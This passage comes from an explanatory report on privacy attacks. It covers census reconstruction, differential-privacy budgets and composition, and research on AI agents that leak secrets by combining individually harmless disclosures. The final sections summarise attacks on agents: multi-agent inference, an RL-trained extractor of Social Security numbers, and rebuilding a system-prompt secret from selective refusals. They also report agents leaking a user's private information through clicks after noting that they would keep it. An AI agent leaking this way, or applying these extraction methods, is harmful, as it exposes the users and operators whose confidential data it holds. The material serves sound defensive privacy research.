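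The 41.2 percent reflects the quality of the commercial lists at least as much as that of the attack. Only 37 percent of the lists' entries agreed with a census record on person, block, sex and age band. Even linking the original census file to the same lists would have given just 49.4 percent. With an accurate list, which the team made from the census responses, the attack was right 77.9 percent of the time and the guesser 76.6 percent.

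Abowd and colleagues' main reply is that the average hides the people at risk. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, anyone who guesses "White" for all ten is right about nine of them. The guess would be right about each of those nine even if that person had never answered the census, so it exposes nobody's answers. To learn the tenth resident's race, the attacker needs information from her own record.

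So the team looked at people who differed from the commonest group in their block, were the only resident of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one solution. These are the results with the commercial lists:

| Method | Correct among all matches | Correct in the vulnerable group |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Guessing the block's commonest group | 45.9% | 3.3% |
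| Guessing at random in proportion to the block's population | 39.9% | 20.9% |

This answers the claim that the attack is only guesswork, but for far fewer people than the 68 million. The attack correctly matched 560,000 people in the vulnerable group using the commercial lists and 2.3 million using the accurate list. The figure of 3.4 million in the paper's abstract is the size of the whole group, including about a million people for whom the attack produced no match. Under a looser definition, the vulnerable group includes nearly 24 million people who differed from the most common group in a block of fewer than 100 residents, and more than half of the matches the attack made for them were correct. The critics are right that a correct match proves little for people in the most common group.

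The team confirmed the identifications by checking them against actual responses. But the team itself played the attacker, and its study doesn't report that any outsider has done the same or that anyone has been harmed. Many people also don't consider their race a secret. Abowd and colleagues reply that census tables could reveal more sensitive facts in the same way, such as an adopted child, a same-sex marriage or more residents than a lease allows, but they didn't try to reconstruct those.

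### The dispute since 2025

The Bureau used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues ran the new system on the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy in the vulnerable group fell from 95 percent to about 22 percent, close to random guessing. Ruggles was not persuaded, and in the title of a 2024 article he called the 2020 confidentiality programme a failure. The *Harvard Data Science Review* accepted the Bureau team's paper in 2025.

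On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in the Bureau's data products. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately and without public comment. A department spokesperson quoted in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) said that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics. Under the order, the Bureau can either publish less detailed figures or withhold them.

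Abowd, a former chief scientist at the Bureau, told the same reporters that the first option would drastically reduce the level of detail. His team had already examined the second and found that, under the suppression rules of the 1980 census, the Bureau would have had to withhold up to 87.7 percent of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts. Even then, the team found no guarantee against reconstruction, because the rules did not withhold the neighbouring figures that would let a reader work out the missing ones.

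The order has already affected other statistics. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year data from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that the plans it describes are out of date.

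The courts have not settled the matter either. Alabama sued in 2021 to block the use of differential privacy in the redistricting data but dropped the case after a court denied its request, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). A 2025 lawsuit over the 2020 census has reached the Supreme Court. But the questions in the government's filing, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues' *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, are whether the challengers may contest the Bureau's method of filling in missing responses, rather than its use of noise, and whether they sued too late.

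The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and invite comments, according to *Census Bureau outlines how the new disclosure avoidance policy will affect its data products*. Outside researchers could then try the reconstruction again. Coarser tables give an attacker fewer equations, but whether that is enough to prevent reconstruction will depend on how many tables the Bureau publishes and how they overlap.

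## Does a fixed budget do better than a judgement at each step?

A system that uses differential privacy, as the Census Bureau did in 2020, adds noise to every answer, counts each answer against a privacy budget fixed in advance, and stops when it has used up the budget. It doesn't check whether the next answer would expose someone.

### The definition

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define differential privacy for neighbouring databases, meaning two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

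Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Dodd's record can make any output at most 10.5 percent more likely. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small probability that this limit fails. Researchers call a guarantee with δ = 0 pure.

The system can protect a count by adding an error y drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). This noise has scale 1/ε, so ε = 0.1 gives a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14.

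Suppose the hospital reports 70 cases of an illness. The error is 10 if the true count is 60, and 9 if it is 61. An error of 9 is e^0.1 times as likely as an error of 10. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the factor is never larger than e^0.1, whatever number the hospital reports. For other statistics, the scale is the largest change that one record can cause, divided by ε.

### What a hundred answers add up to

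The employer who compared 417 cases with 418 can still ask both questions. At ε = 0.1, each noisy answer changes the employer's odds that the newcomer is ill by a factor of at most e^0.1, so the two together change them by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the employer started with even odds, it would end up at most 55 percent sure that the newcomer is ill.

When answers are combined, their factors multiply, so their epsilons add. This property, called composition, holds even when each question depends on earlier answers, because each answer's limit applies regardless of what the questioner has already seen. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* credits the success of differential privacy to this property, since the greatest threat to privacy comes from combining pieces of information.

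Simple addition gives 100 answers at ε = 0.1 a total ε of 10. Smith (2025) notes in *Advanced Composition* that nobody can prove a better general total for pure differential privacy. But allowing a small δ lowers the total considerably.

Rogers and colleagues use a result from *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) that helps to explain why. Anyone can imitate a pure procedure with ε = 0.1 by tossing a coin that points to the truth 52.5 percent of the time and then processing the result. Each toss moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by 0.1. Over 100 tosses, it moves by 10 only if they all point the same way, which happens about once in 10²⁸ attempts. Usually most of the moves cancel out.

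The advanced composition theorem turns this into a bound. For k answers,

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 5.26, so the total is about 6.3.

The table shows what such totals mean for a questioner who starts out 50 percent or 0.1 percent sure that somebody is ill.

| Total ε | Largest factor for the odds | Most he can be sure, from 50% | Most he can be sure, from 0.1% |
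|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 6.3 | 550 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 96% |

The limit in the third row also has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The totals are worst cases. If a questioner knows every diagnosis but one and uses all 100 questions on the same count, he guesses the last diagnosis correctly about 69 percent of the time. A total of 6.3 therefore guarantees little privacy, though questioners usually learn much less than it allows.

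OpenDP's *lecture 7 composition* expresses the limit in terms of detection rates. An attacker's rate of correct accusations is at most e^ε times his rate of false ones, plus δ. If he wrongly accuses one healthy person in 100 of being ill, he can identify at most 2.7 percent of ill people at ε = 1. At ε = 6.3, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so doesn't limit him.

### Which of the auditor's problems disappear

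An auditor has to guess what the questioner has learned elsewhere, such as Engel's own salary, but differential privacy doesn't require this guess. Dwork and colleagues describe an adversary who knows an entire dataset and one additional record, yet still cannot determine from the noisy answers whether that record is in the database.

The guarantee covers only what the budgeted answers add to what is already known. If the college has printed the women's exact payroll, noise in later answers can't make that figure secret again. But those answers still change the odds about Dodd by no more than their total privacy loss allows.

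A fixed budget is also much easier to compute than an audit. Deciding whether exact counts expose somebody is coNP-complete, while the budget needs only a sum. Finding the smallest valid total is harder. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, call the formula for it computationally intractable, and Murtagh and Vadhan (2018), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, study the problem in detail. This difficulty matters less than it does in auditing, because a rough sum may stop the questions too early but doesn't miss a compromise, whereas elimination can miss one with yes/no data.

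A refusal reveals nothing about the records if the amount each answer deducts from the budget doesn't depend on them. The questioner can then predict when the budget will run out, so the stopping rule is simulatable. If the system deducted less for questions about illnesses that were common in the records, he could learn from an early stop that an illness was rare.

The system also doesn't have to recognise disguised questions. A reworded or padded question uses as much of the budget as any other, and the total used covers whatever the questioner can work out by combining the answers. But as with an audit log, all users have to share one budget, so one user can use up what the others need.

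Several organisations may also hold data on the same person. *Composition Basics* stresses that leakage accumulates across independent analyses. If two hospitals each use a budget of 1 on the same patient, the total for that patient is 2, and neither hospital can enforce a lower limit alone.

### Charges chosen along the way

The advanced formula assumes that the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each are fixed beforehand, but researchers rarely work that way. A researcher may keep asking for noisy counts until a result looks interesting, then use the rest of the budget on a precise answer.

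Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for this. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and halts before the charges exceed it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and gives a running upper limit on the privacy lost so far. Both use only the charges, and both are valid if they add them up.

Rogers and colleagues showed that putting the actual charges into the advanced formula doesn't always work. The formula's bound is low after a few answers and rises with the number of answers. A questioner can watch how the odds move and stop when they happen to exceed the bound. He has many chances to do this, while the theorem covers only one stopping point fixed in advance. An odometer must allow for all of these chances, and they proved that it cannot always match the advanced bound. A filter is easier to build because it only has to keep the loss below one fixed limit.

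Whitehouse and colleagues later built a filter as tight as advanced composition, including the constants. It lets the questioner continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) Σεᵢ²) + ½ Σεᵢ² ≤ ε,

where the sums include the next question's charge and ε is the budget. Applied to the example of 100 answers at 0.1, the published formulas give these totals:

| Method | Total ε | Can the questioner choose charges as he goes? |
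|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10.0 | Yes |
| Advanced composition, as above | 6.3 | No |
| Rogers and colleagues' filter | 8.7 | Yes |
| Rogers and colleagues' odometer, for 10,000 records | 11.0 | Yes |
| Whitehouse and colleagues' filter | 5.8 | Yes |

All rows except the first use δ = 0.000001. In this example the odometer's formula does worse than simple addition, which supports Whitehouse and colleagues' complaint that large constants made the early tools impractical.

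*Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends filters to several interactive procedures that run at the same time.

When a count is released with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, its charge is μ = 1/σ, and the total for several counts is the square root of the sum of their squared charges. A hundred counts with σ = 10 have a total of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that earlier researchers proved this rule still holds when the questioner chooses the charges as he goes.

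The most precise method tracks everything each answer could reveal, instead of reducing it to a single number. Regehr and colleagues and, independently, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, proved that a natural filter based on this method can fail. The filter combines the full descriptions of what each answer could reveal and stops when the combination exceeds the budget.

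Suppose the questioner can choose between two second questions, one that always reveals a little and one that usually reveals nothing but occasionally reveals a lot. Neither is more revealing in every respect, and either may fit the budget when combined with the first question. But if he chooses between them according to the first answer, he can learn more than the budget allows. The filter still approves every step, because it checks only the questions he asked and doesn't account for how the first answer determined his choice of the second.

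Tran and colleagues found that this failure occurs even with a type of noise commonly used to train machine-learning models privately. Regehr and colleagues showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, the natural filter is valid for every budget only if all permitted questions and their combinations can be ranked from least to most revealing. They also showed that when a budget is stated as ε and δ, both parameters may exceed their intended values, but only by a factor that grows very slowly with the number of rounds and with 1/ε and 1/δ.

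### The price of not knowing the next question

A budget lets the questioner choose each question in light of earlier answers. But Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2016), in *Make Up Your Mind*, compared three settings and showed that answering step by step is much harder for some kinds of question. In the offline setting, the system receives all the questions before it answers any. In the online setting, the questioner fixes the list in advance, but the system must answer each question before it receives the next. In the adaptive setting, the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

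For arbitrary counting questions, the three settings are essentially equivalent. The offline and online settings differ for a special family called prefix queries. Each record is a string of 0s and 1s, and the answer to a prefix query is the share of records that begin with any string on a given list.

Suppose a system holds the records 1110, 0010, 0101 and 0110 and receives three questions, each asking what fraction of the records begin with a string on a list. The lists are {1}, {01, 10} and {001, 011}. If the system knows all three lists, it can shorten each record to the longest listed string that the record begins with, which gives 1, 001, 01 and 011. The answers are still 1/4, 2/4 and 2/4, but far fewer records are now possible. Differentially private methods can answer a huge number of questions when the range of possible records is small.

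When questions arrive one at a time, the system can't yet determine how to shorten the records. Bun and colleagues construct a sequence in which each new question contains the bits that the earlier questions asked about. If the system received all the questions at once, it could read the earlier answers from the last question with no loss of privacy, because the questioner wrote that question. When they arrive one at a time, it has to answer the earlier questions from the records before it sees the last one.

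Suppose every answer must be within 0.01 of the true share. With n records, the system can answer at least 2^(c√n) prefix queries offline, for some constant c, but only on the order of n² online. In slides on the same work, Bun and colleagues raise the offline exponent from √n to n^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the guarantee allows a small δ.

The result concerns growth rates more than everyday use. With the constants in its proof, it rules out online answers only beyond about 1,660n² questions for a database of n records, which is 166 billion questions for a hospital with 10,000 records.

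The gap between online and adaptive is even larger, but the questions are stranger. Each one asks for a list of diagnoses that matches the true list slightly better than chance and is otherwise as unrelated as possible to other lists the questioner names. If he has to name those lists in advance, the system can make one very noisy copy of the records and use it to answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n.

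An attacker who can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers can refer to those answers in the next question, which forces the system to make a fresh noisy copy of the diagnoses each time. If each copy gets about 55 percent of the diagnoses right, with independent errors, a majority vote over 101 copies gets about 84 percent right. A differentially private system cannot let the diagnoses be recovered this accurately, so it can answer only a constant number of these questions, however many records it holds.

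Bun and colleagues call both families somewhat contrived and also examine a more natural one, which asks what share of values lie below a threshold. Under pure differential privacy, a system can answer exponentially many such questions offline but only on the order of n online. With a small δ, it can answer exponentially many even when the questioner adapts. They leave open whether any family of counting questions separates the online and adaptive settings.

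### Objections to budgets

Noise can make answers about small groups useless. At ε = 0.1, the college's count of women in computer science would be 2 plus an error of about 14. If salaries can be as high as $40K, the noise in a salary total would have a scale of $400K, more than twice the entire payroll of $194K. The usual reply is that with much less noise, the data would be open to attack. Dwork and colleagues find that the accuracy that differential privacy allows matches the limits set by known attacks.

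That reply is convincing for a system that answers many questions about arbitrary groups, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs one figure about a rare disease. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* says that the method hides the contributions of small groups by design, and calls the risk of excluding minorities a very hard problem.

Another complaint is that the budget runs out. An auditor can give up to 9,999 exact independent sums about a hospital's 10,000 patients. With a pure budget of 1 and simple addition of privacy losses, the same number of counts would have errors larger than the number of patients. Normal noise can be far smaller. A standard deviation of 100, about the √n level that prevents reconstruction, keeps the total μ for 9,999 counts at 1.

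Good planning makes a budget last longer. In a table that places each patient in exactly one category, changing one record alters at most two cells by 1 each. Adding noise with a scale of 2/ε to each cell therefore protects the whole table and uses only ε of the budget, however many categories the table has. Anyone can also reuse published answers without using more of the budget, since processing them further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

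Some questions need only a rough reply. Bun and colleagues describe an algorithm that reports whether a statistic is above, below or close to a threshold. The number of records it needs grows with the square root of the number of "close" reports, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Even so, a system that keeps using up its budget eventually has to stop answering, and waiting doesn't restore the budget if the records stay the same.

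There is no consensus on the right value of ε, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. According to the University of Washington's slides, practical applications tend to favour accuracy over privacy. Defenders of a fixed budget can reply that publishing ε at least makes that compromise visible and lets people compare the totals for different systems, which makes the choice easier to debate.

A stated ε can also be misleading if one person has several records. Bun and colleagues cite the standard rule that, under pure differential privacy, changing c records can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^(cε). If a hospital stores each visit separately and promises ε = 1 per record, a patient with five visits gets the weaker guarantee of ε = 5.

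Finally, outsiders can still learn facts about a group. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a known smoker. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a privacy breach, because the insurer could have learned the same thing if the smoker had not taken part. That is reasonable for medical research, but it leaves some secrets outside the guarantee. A hospital may want to hide its overall infection rate, but differential privacy for patients lets outsiders estimate that rate accurately. A recruiting agent's salary limit is also not one person's record among many, and the agent discloses it in free text, where it is much harder to decide how much of the budget each sentence should use.

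## Do AI agents leak secrets through disclosures that each look harmless?

An AI agent can leak a secret by stating it, or by making several statements that each look harmless but together reveal it. Suppose a recruiting agent must not disclose that a job's salary limit is $60,000. On Monday it tells an applicant that the offer is $54,000, and on Thursday it mentions that the company's offers start 10 percent below the limit. The applicant can now calculate the limit. A check on each message alone would stop the agent from writing "$60,000" but would probably pass both of these messages.

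Researchers published several experiments in 2025 and 2026 on whether AI agents leak secrets this way. The results seem to conflict, largely because some experiments counted the times agents stated a secret outright, while others tested what could be inferred by combining harmless statements.

### Harmless answers from several agents

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests only leaks that come from combining individually harmless answers. In its scenarios, several agents each hold one table. One table might link customer numbers to names, another might link customer numbers to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can work out that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. They can then infer that he is probably worried about his heart,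 which no single agent could have told them.

The study used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion to draw and others with a harmless one. The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The defending agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask and in what order, so the results approximate a worst case and don't estimate how often such leaks happen. The table shows the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely.

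| What each defending agent took into account | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own table | 31.1% | 34.1% | 70.5% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8% | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| Also the earlier questions | 29.8% | 39.1% | 92.1% |

The study describes these failures as blocked attacks, but in the first row that gives two of the models too much credit. When Qwen3-32B defended its own table, the attacker failed in 31.1 percent of the sensitive scenarios, and an honest questioner failed in the same share of the harmless ones. For Gemini, both figures were 34.1 percent. These agents apparently treated the two kinds of question alike, so many of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes. Only GPT-5 clearly distinguished between them, with the attacker failing in 70.5 percent of cases and the honest questioner in 36.4 percent.

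The last row is closest to query auditing, since the agents could compare a new question with earlier ones. GPT-5 gained 16 points, and honest questioners lost almost nothing, but Qwen3-32B dropped six points. With 119 scenarios, Qwen3-32B's drop could be chance, though GPT-5's gain is less likely to be. Audit Expert applies a fixed calculation to its log, while an agent has to notice what the entries in its log imply, which a weaker model may fail to do.

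Each agent in that row also saw only the questions it received, much like a database that keeps a separate log for each site. When the agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, the attacker failed in 86.5 to 89.9 percent of cases. The veto may explain more of this than the pooling. A single Qwen3-32B agent that voted several times, and refused if any vote was against answering, stopped 97.1 percent of attacks without seeing the other agents' histories. But honest questioners then succeeded only 57.4 percent of the time.

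In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy research on agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) describe leakage by combination as the outcome "least addressed by per-step controls". Access control, one of the most mature protections they review, decides which data an agent may reach. It does nothing against combination, because the attacker needs only answers that the agents are allowed to give. Of the nine types of protection in the survey, they credit only information-flow control with covering both combination and inference over a session. It labels data and tracks it from step to step.

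That assessment comes from a reading of the literature, not a new experiment, as does the survey's finding that none of 13 benchmarks tests an agent across databases, documents, tools, memory and other agents under one privacy policy. An agent could therefore pass a separate test for each and still leak a value that it read from a database, stored in memory and later sent to another agent. Consistent with the survey's view, Patil and colleagues found that a list of forbidden combinations, without any history, barely changed how often the attacker succeeded.

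### What users give away over time

Information also accumulates in the other direction, from user to agent. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) studies users who reveal their name, city, employer and income in separate messages to a model on someone else's servers. Filters for personal information usually examine one message at a time, but CAMP keeps a running score for the whole conversation. It adds up a weight for each type of detail seen so far, then multiplies the total by a factor that grows by 0.3 with each additional type.

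A name alone scores 0.6, which is its weight. Adding a city, with a weight of 0.5, raises the score to (0.6 + 0.5) × 1.3 = 1.43. Adding a salary, with a weight of 0.6, raises it to (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.6) × 1.6 = 2.72. Once the score reaches a threshold (2 in the main test), the system replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones.

Panjwani compared CAMP with a per-message filter on four conversations of seven to ten turns. The filter let through three to six types of personal detail in each conversation, while CAMP reportedly let through none. This is weak evidence, because Panjwani wrote the conversations to display the problem and nobody tried to identify a person from the details.

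The reported zero is also doubtful. CAMP sends messages unchanged until the score reaches the threshold. In the conversation on general topics, the score had passed 1.5 by turn 3, but the system didn't intervene until turn 5. No single type of detail has a weight above 1, so the model must already have received at least two real details, and rewriting the history later can't undo that.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) is a much larger study of how earlier disclosures lead to further ones. It used 300 simulated users built from US census survey records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income and citizenship. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent that either could or couldn't consult summaries of earlier conversations. The agents ran on four models: two versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek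 V4-Flash. After every fifth conversation, the model running the agent read all the summaries and guessed the user's attributes.

With all four models, the summaries eventually revealed more about the user when the agent could consult them during the conversations. The gap generally widened over time, although early on the conversations with memory sometimes revealed less. Conversations with memory were shorter and contained fewer words from the user, so the gap didn't arise simply because users talked more.

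Kaneko and his colleagues traced the difference to what the agent said. For example, a user might mention changing shifts, and in a later conversation the agent assumes the user works shifts. The user confirms this and adds a detail, which goes into the next summary. In opening messages, before the agent had replied, users gave exact values about equally often whether the agent had memory (21.2 percent of messages) or not (20.5 percent). In later messages, they did so 18.5 percent of the time with memory and 12.1 percent without. Most of the extra values concerned attributes the user had already hinted at, so partial disclosures tended to become exact.

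To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers continued some of the runs for ten more conversations while removing the agent's references to a random set of attributes. Users gave an exact value for the first time in 37 cases per thousand for those attributes, compared with 58 per thousand for the rest. The reduction was 2.3 times what the researchers would have expected if each reference affected only the user's next message.

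This is good evidence that disclosures accumulate, but the user is the one disclosing, and the study measures what somebody could infer from the agent's records. The inferences draw on hints as well as outright statements, since memory still increased leakage when a filter rejected every message in which a user stated or confirmed an attribute. Evidence from real people is limited. In a pilot with eight participants who were told not to state any attributes, the model made more first-time inferences about every one of them with memory switched on.

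### Twenty turns of routine work

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured outright disclosure of a secret separately from leaks that arise when disclosures are combined. They used 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, in which agents cooperate on a task involving confidential information. They ran each scenario twice, with a different value for the secret each time, for a total of 970 runs. The agents used Qwen3-32B and followed a script of up to 20 turns. A second model judged whether the agents had disclosed the secret, including in paraphrase.

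The figures below cover the agents' messages, final answers, visible reasoning and finished documents.

| By turn | Average number of secrets disclosed per run | Runs with a first disclosure since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 188 |
| 5 | 0.230 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.321 | 69 |

Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked one secret per run, and by the end the agents had disclosed it in 32 percent of runs. Of the 311 first disclosures, 60.5 percent came between turns 1 and 3, and the researchers find no evidence of sustained accumulation. Each run could add to the total only once, so a run with an early disclosure couldn't add to it later.

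An agent that has kept a secret for ten turns may still give it away, though. The last ten turns accounted for 22 percent of first disclosures, or about seven per turn, compared with about four per turn between turns 6 and 10.

The type of question mattered far more than the number of turns. When one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, the reply disclosed the secret in 574 of 2,212 turns, or 25.9 percent. In other kinds of turn, such as handing over a task or explaining a decision, the rate was between 0.9 and 2.7 percent. Requests for confirmation made up only 8 percent of turns but 58 percent of those with a disclosure. Questioners exploited the same weakness in early attacks on databases, when they guessed a salary and checked whether the count changed.

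These requests led to about 85 percent of first disclosures, so when a secret first came out depended heavily on where the script placed them. Placing the requests for confirmation later might have produced a different timing curve.

All these figures concern outright disclosure. Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for cases where someone could work out the secret by combining material that didn't disclose it. They examined 2,954 single channels (such as one agent's messages or a shared memory), 3,195 pairs of channels, and 172,949 pairs of agents that might pool what they had seen. The judging model flagged 550 of these 179,098 as possible cases, but the researchers checked each one by hand and rejected them all. In 60 of them, for example, one of the two agents had already seen the secret.

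This doesn't contradict the results on John's purchases. Patil and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the pieces would fit together, and told the attacker which pieces to collect. In the routine tasks, nobody was collecting pieces, and some secrets, such as account numbers, can't be worked out from harmless parts. The routine tests also covered only pairs, while the conclusion about John needs three tables. So pieces often combined to reveal a secret when an attacker knew what to ask, but rarely or never did in routine work. Neither study shows how often a real company's agents hold pieces that fit together.

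Ogundoyin and Ikram compared a basic arrangement of two agents with larger ones of up to ten. Their main finding is that in the larger arrangements the secret often reached agents that had no need for it, although the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure hardly changed. In a hierarchy of seven agents, the secret reached one of the added agents in about half of the scenarios. The rate depended strongly on the model, ranging across the larger arrangements from 9.3 to 11.5 percent with Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 57.1 to 65.8 percent with GPT-5 mini. An agent that checks only its own past messages will miss what the others have passed on.

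### Secrets that show in ordinary work

An agent can also give away a secret through text or actions that don't seem to be about it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story, but when it was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow. A second model, given a secret word, picked out the story by a model that had received that word up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

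Several such stories could together be strong evidence, even though each is weak alone. If each of nine stories had a 79 percent chance of pointing to the right secret, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since a model's stories may all mislead the reader in the same way.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for indirect traces of this kind and found no convincing ones. They used 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tool calls, to predict which of two secret values the agents held. Accuracy peaked at 56.6 percent by turn 5 and was back at 50 percent by turn 20. They attribute the peak to how they constructed the runs, not to the secret. Their test ignored the wording of the messages, which is where the secret leaked in the stories.

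Even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless outputs still carry some information about it, and *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which extracted complete US Social Security numbers from realistic agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits of information. If each reply gave away only a tenth of a bit, about 300 replies could be enough to determine the number, and a filter that searches each reply for it would find nothing.

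Agents can also reveal secrets through their actions. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse the web for a person and know something private about that person. In 1,383 of 7,630 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it wouldn't share the information, but in 784 of those sessions (56.7 percent) it leaked the information anyway. In one case, Claude noted that it wouldn't tell a new site which subscription plan the user had. It then opened the site's guide to the Plus plan, which revealed the user's plan to the site.

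These agents had recognised the secret and intended to protect it, but didn't treat a click as a disclosure. An agent that checks only the text of its messages would make the same mistake, even with a complete record of past messages.

### When the refusal is the leak

Models sometimes state a secret while refusing to reveal it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which an attacker tried to get a protected value from a model that had already seen it. The value appeared in 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. These answers disclosed the value outright, so a filter on each message could catch them. Three of the nine model configurations never leaked.

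A refusal can also reveal a secret, as when a database auditor refuses only if the true answer would be dangerous. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) has the most direct test of this in language models. Researchers put a secret string in the models' system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, and asked the models to repeat a list of three-character strings that included one fragment of the secret. Some models repeated everything except the fragment and explained that it overlapped with confidential information. Others refused the entire request. A DeepSeek model refused when the fragment was in the list, without mentioning a secret or giving a reason.

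An attacker could use this to rebuild the secret piece by piece. If the secret consists of letters and digits, there are 62³ = 238,328 possible three-character fragments, and testing them all would take about 9,200 lists of 26. But once the attacker knows that "Hpw" is in the secret, the next fragment must begin with "pw", which leaves only 62 possibilities, or three lists. The paper leaves a full study of this weakness for later work, so it is unclear how reliably the attack would succeed. A model that refused to repeat any list of meaningless strings would reveal nothing this way, because its refusals, like those of a simulatable auditor, would not depend on the secret.

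Choosing a vague option, like refusing, can let a site infer that an agent is withholding something. In one scenario in *AgentTell*, Gemini chose general help because opening the guide to the Plus plan would have revealed the user's subscription. That protects the user only if agents with nothing to hide often choose general help too.

Users can also reveal sensitive information by refusing to discuss it. Kaneko and his colleagues studied simulated users who could decline to discuss an attribute that the agent had mentioned. Users without health insurance declined more often than those with it, by 14 percentage points, and non-citizens declined more often than citizens, by 19 points. After a refusal, the model's next guess shifted towards the sensitive answer, which made it more accurate for uninsured people and less accurate for insured people.

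## How should an agent decide whether one more disclosure is safe?

The parts of a query auditor's task and an AI agent's correspond roughly as follows.

| In a statistical database | For an AI agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential records | Confidential files, messages and memories | Most are prose, with no fixed list of values |
| A query | An outsider's request, or a tool call that the agent makes itself | The agent can disclose something nobody asked for |
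| An answer | A message, a search term, a click or a finished document | The meaning depends on wording and context |
| A denial | A refusal, a redaction or a change of subject | Each form can reveal something different |
| The log of answers | The agent's memory of what it has disclosed | It is often only a summary, and other agents may hold parts of it |

### Which results carry over

The theorems about databases apply directly when an agent answers aggregate questions. Suppose a hospital's assistant turns English questions into database queries and reports the counts. Trackers and reconstruction attacks work on these counts because they require only the answers. If the assistant reports enough accurate counts, it exposes the patients, however carefully it considers each question.

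The hardness results also apply to a language model, which is no more likely than any other program to judge every log of exact yes/no counts both quickly and correctly.

The defences also work for an agent if they operate outside the model. The hospital can let its assistant reach the records only through a tool that adds noise to each count and deducts from a privacy budget. The assistant then never receives an exact count, and nothing it writes about the noisy counts can weaken the privacy guarantee.

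Most of an agent's confidential material isn't a table of records, though, so the theorems apply only by analogy. A proof about auditing requires a list of the databases the questioner considers possible and a fixed answer for each. With a file of letters about a merger, nobody has listed what the letters might have said, and the agent can describe them in countless ways.

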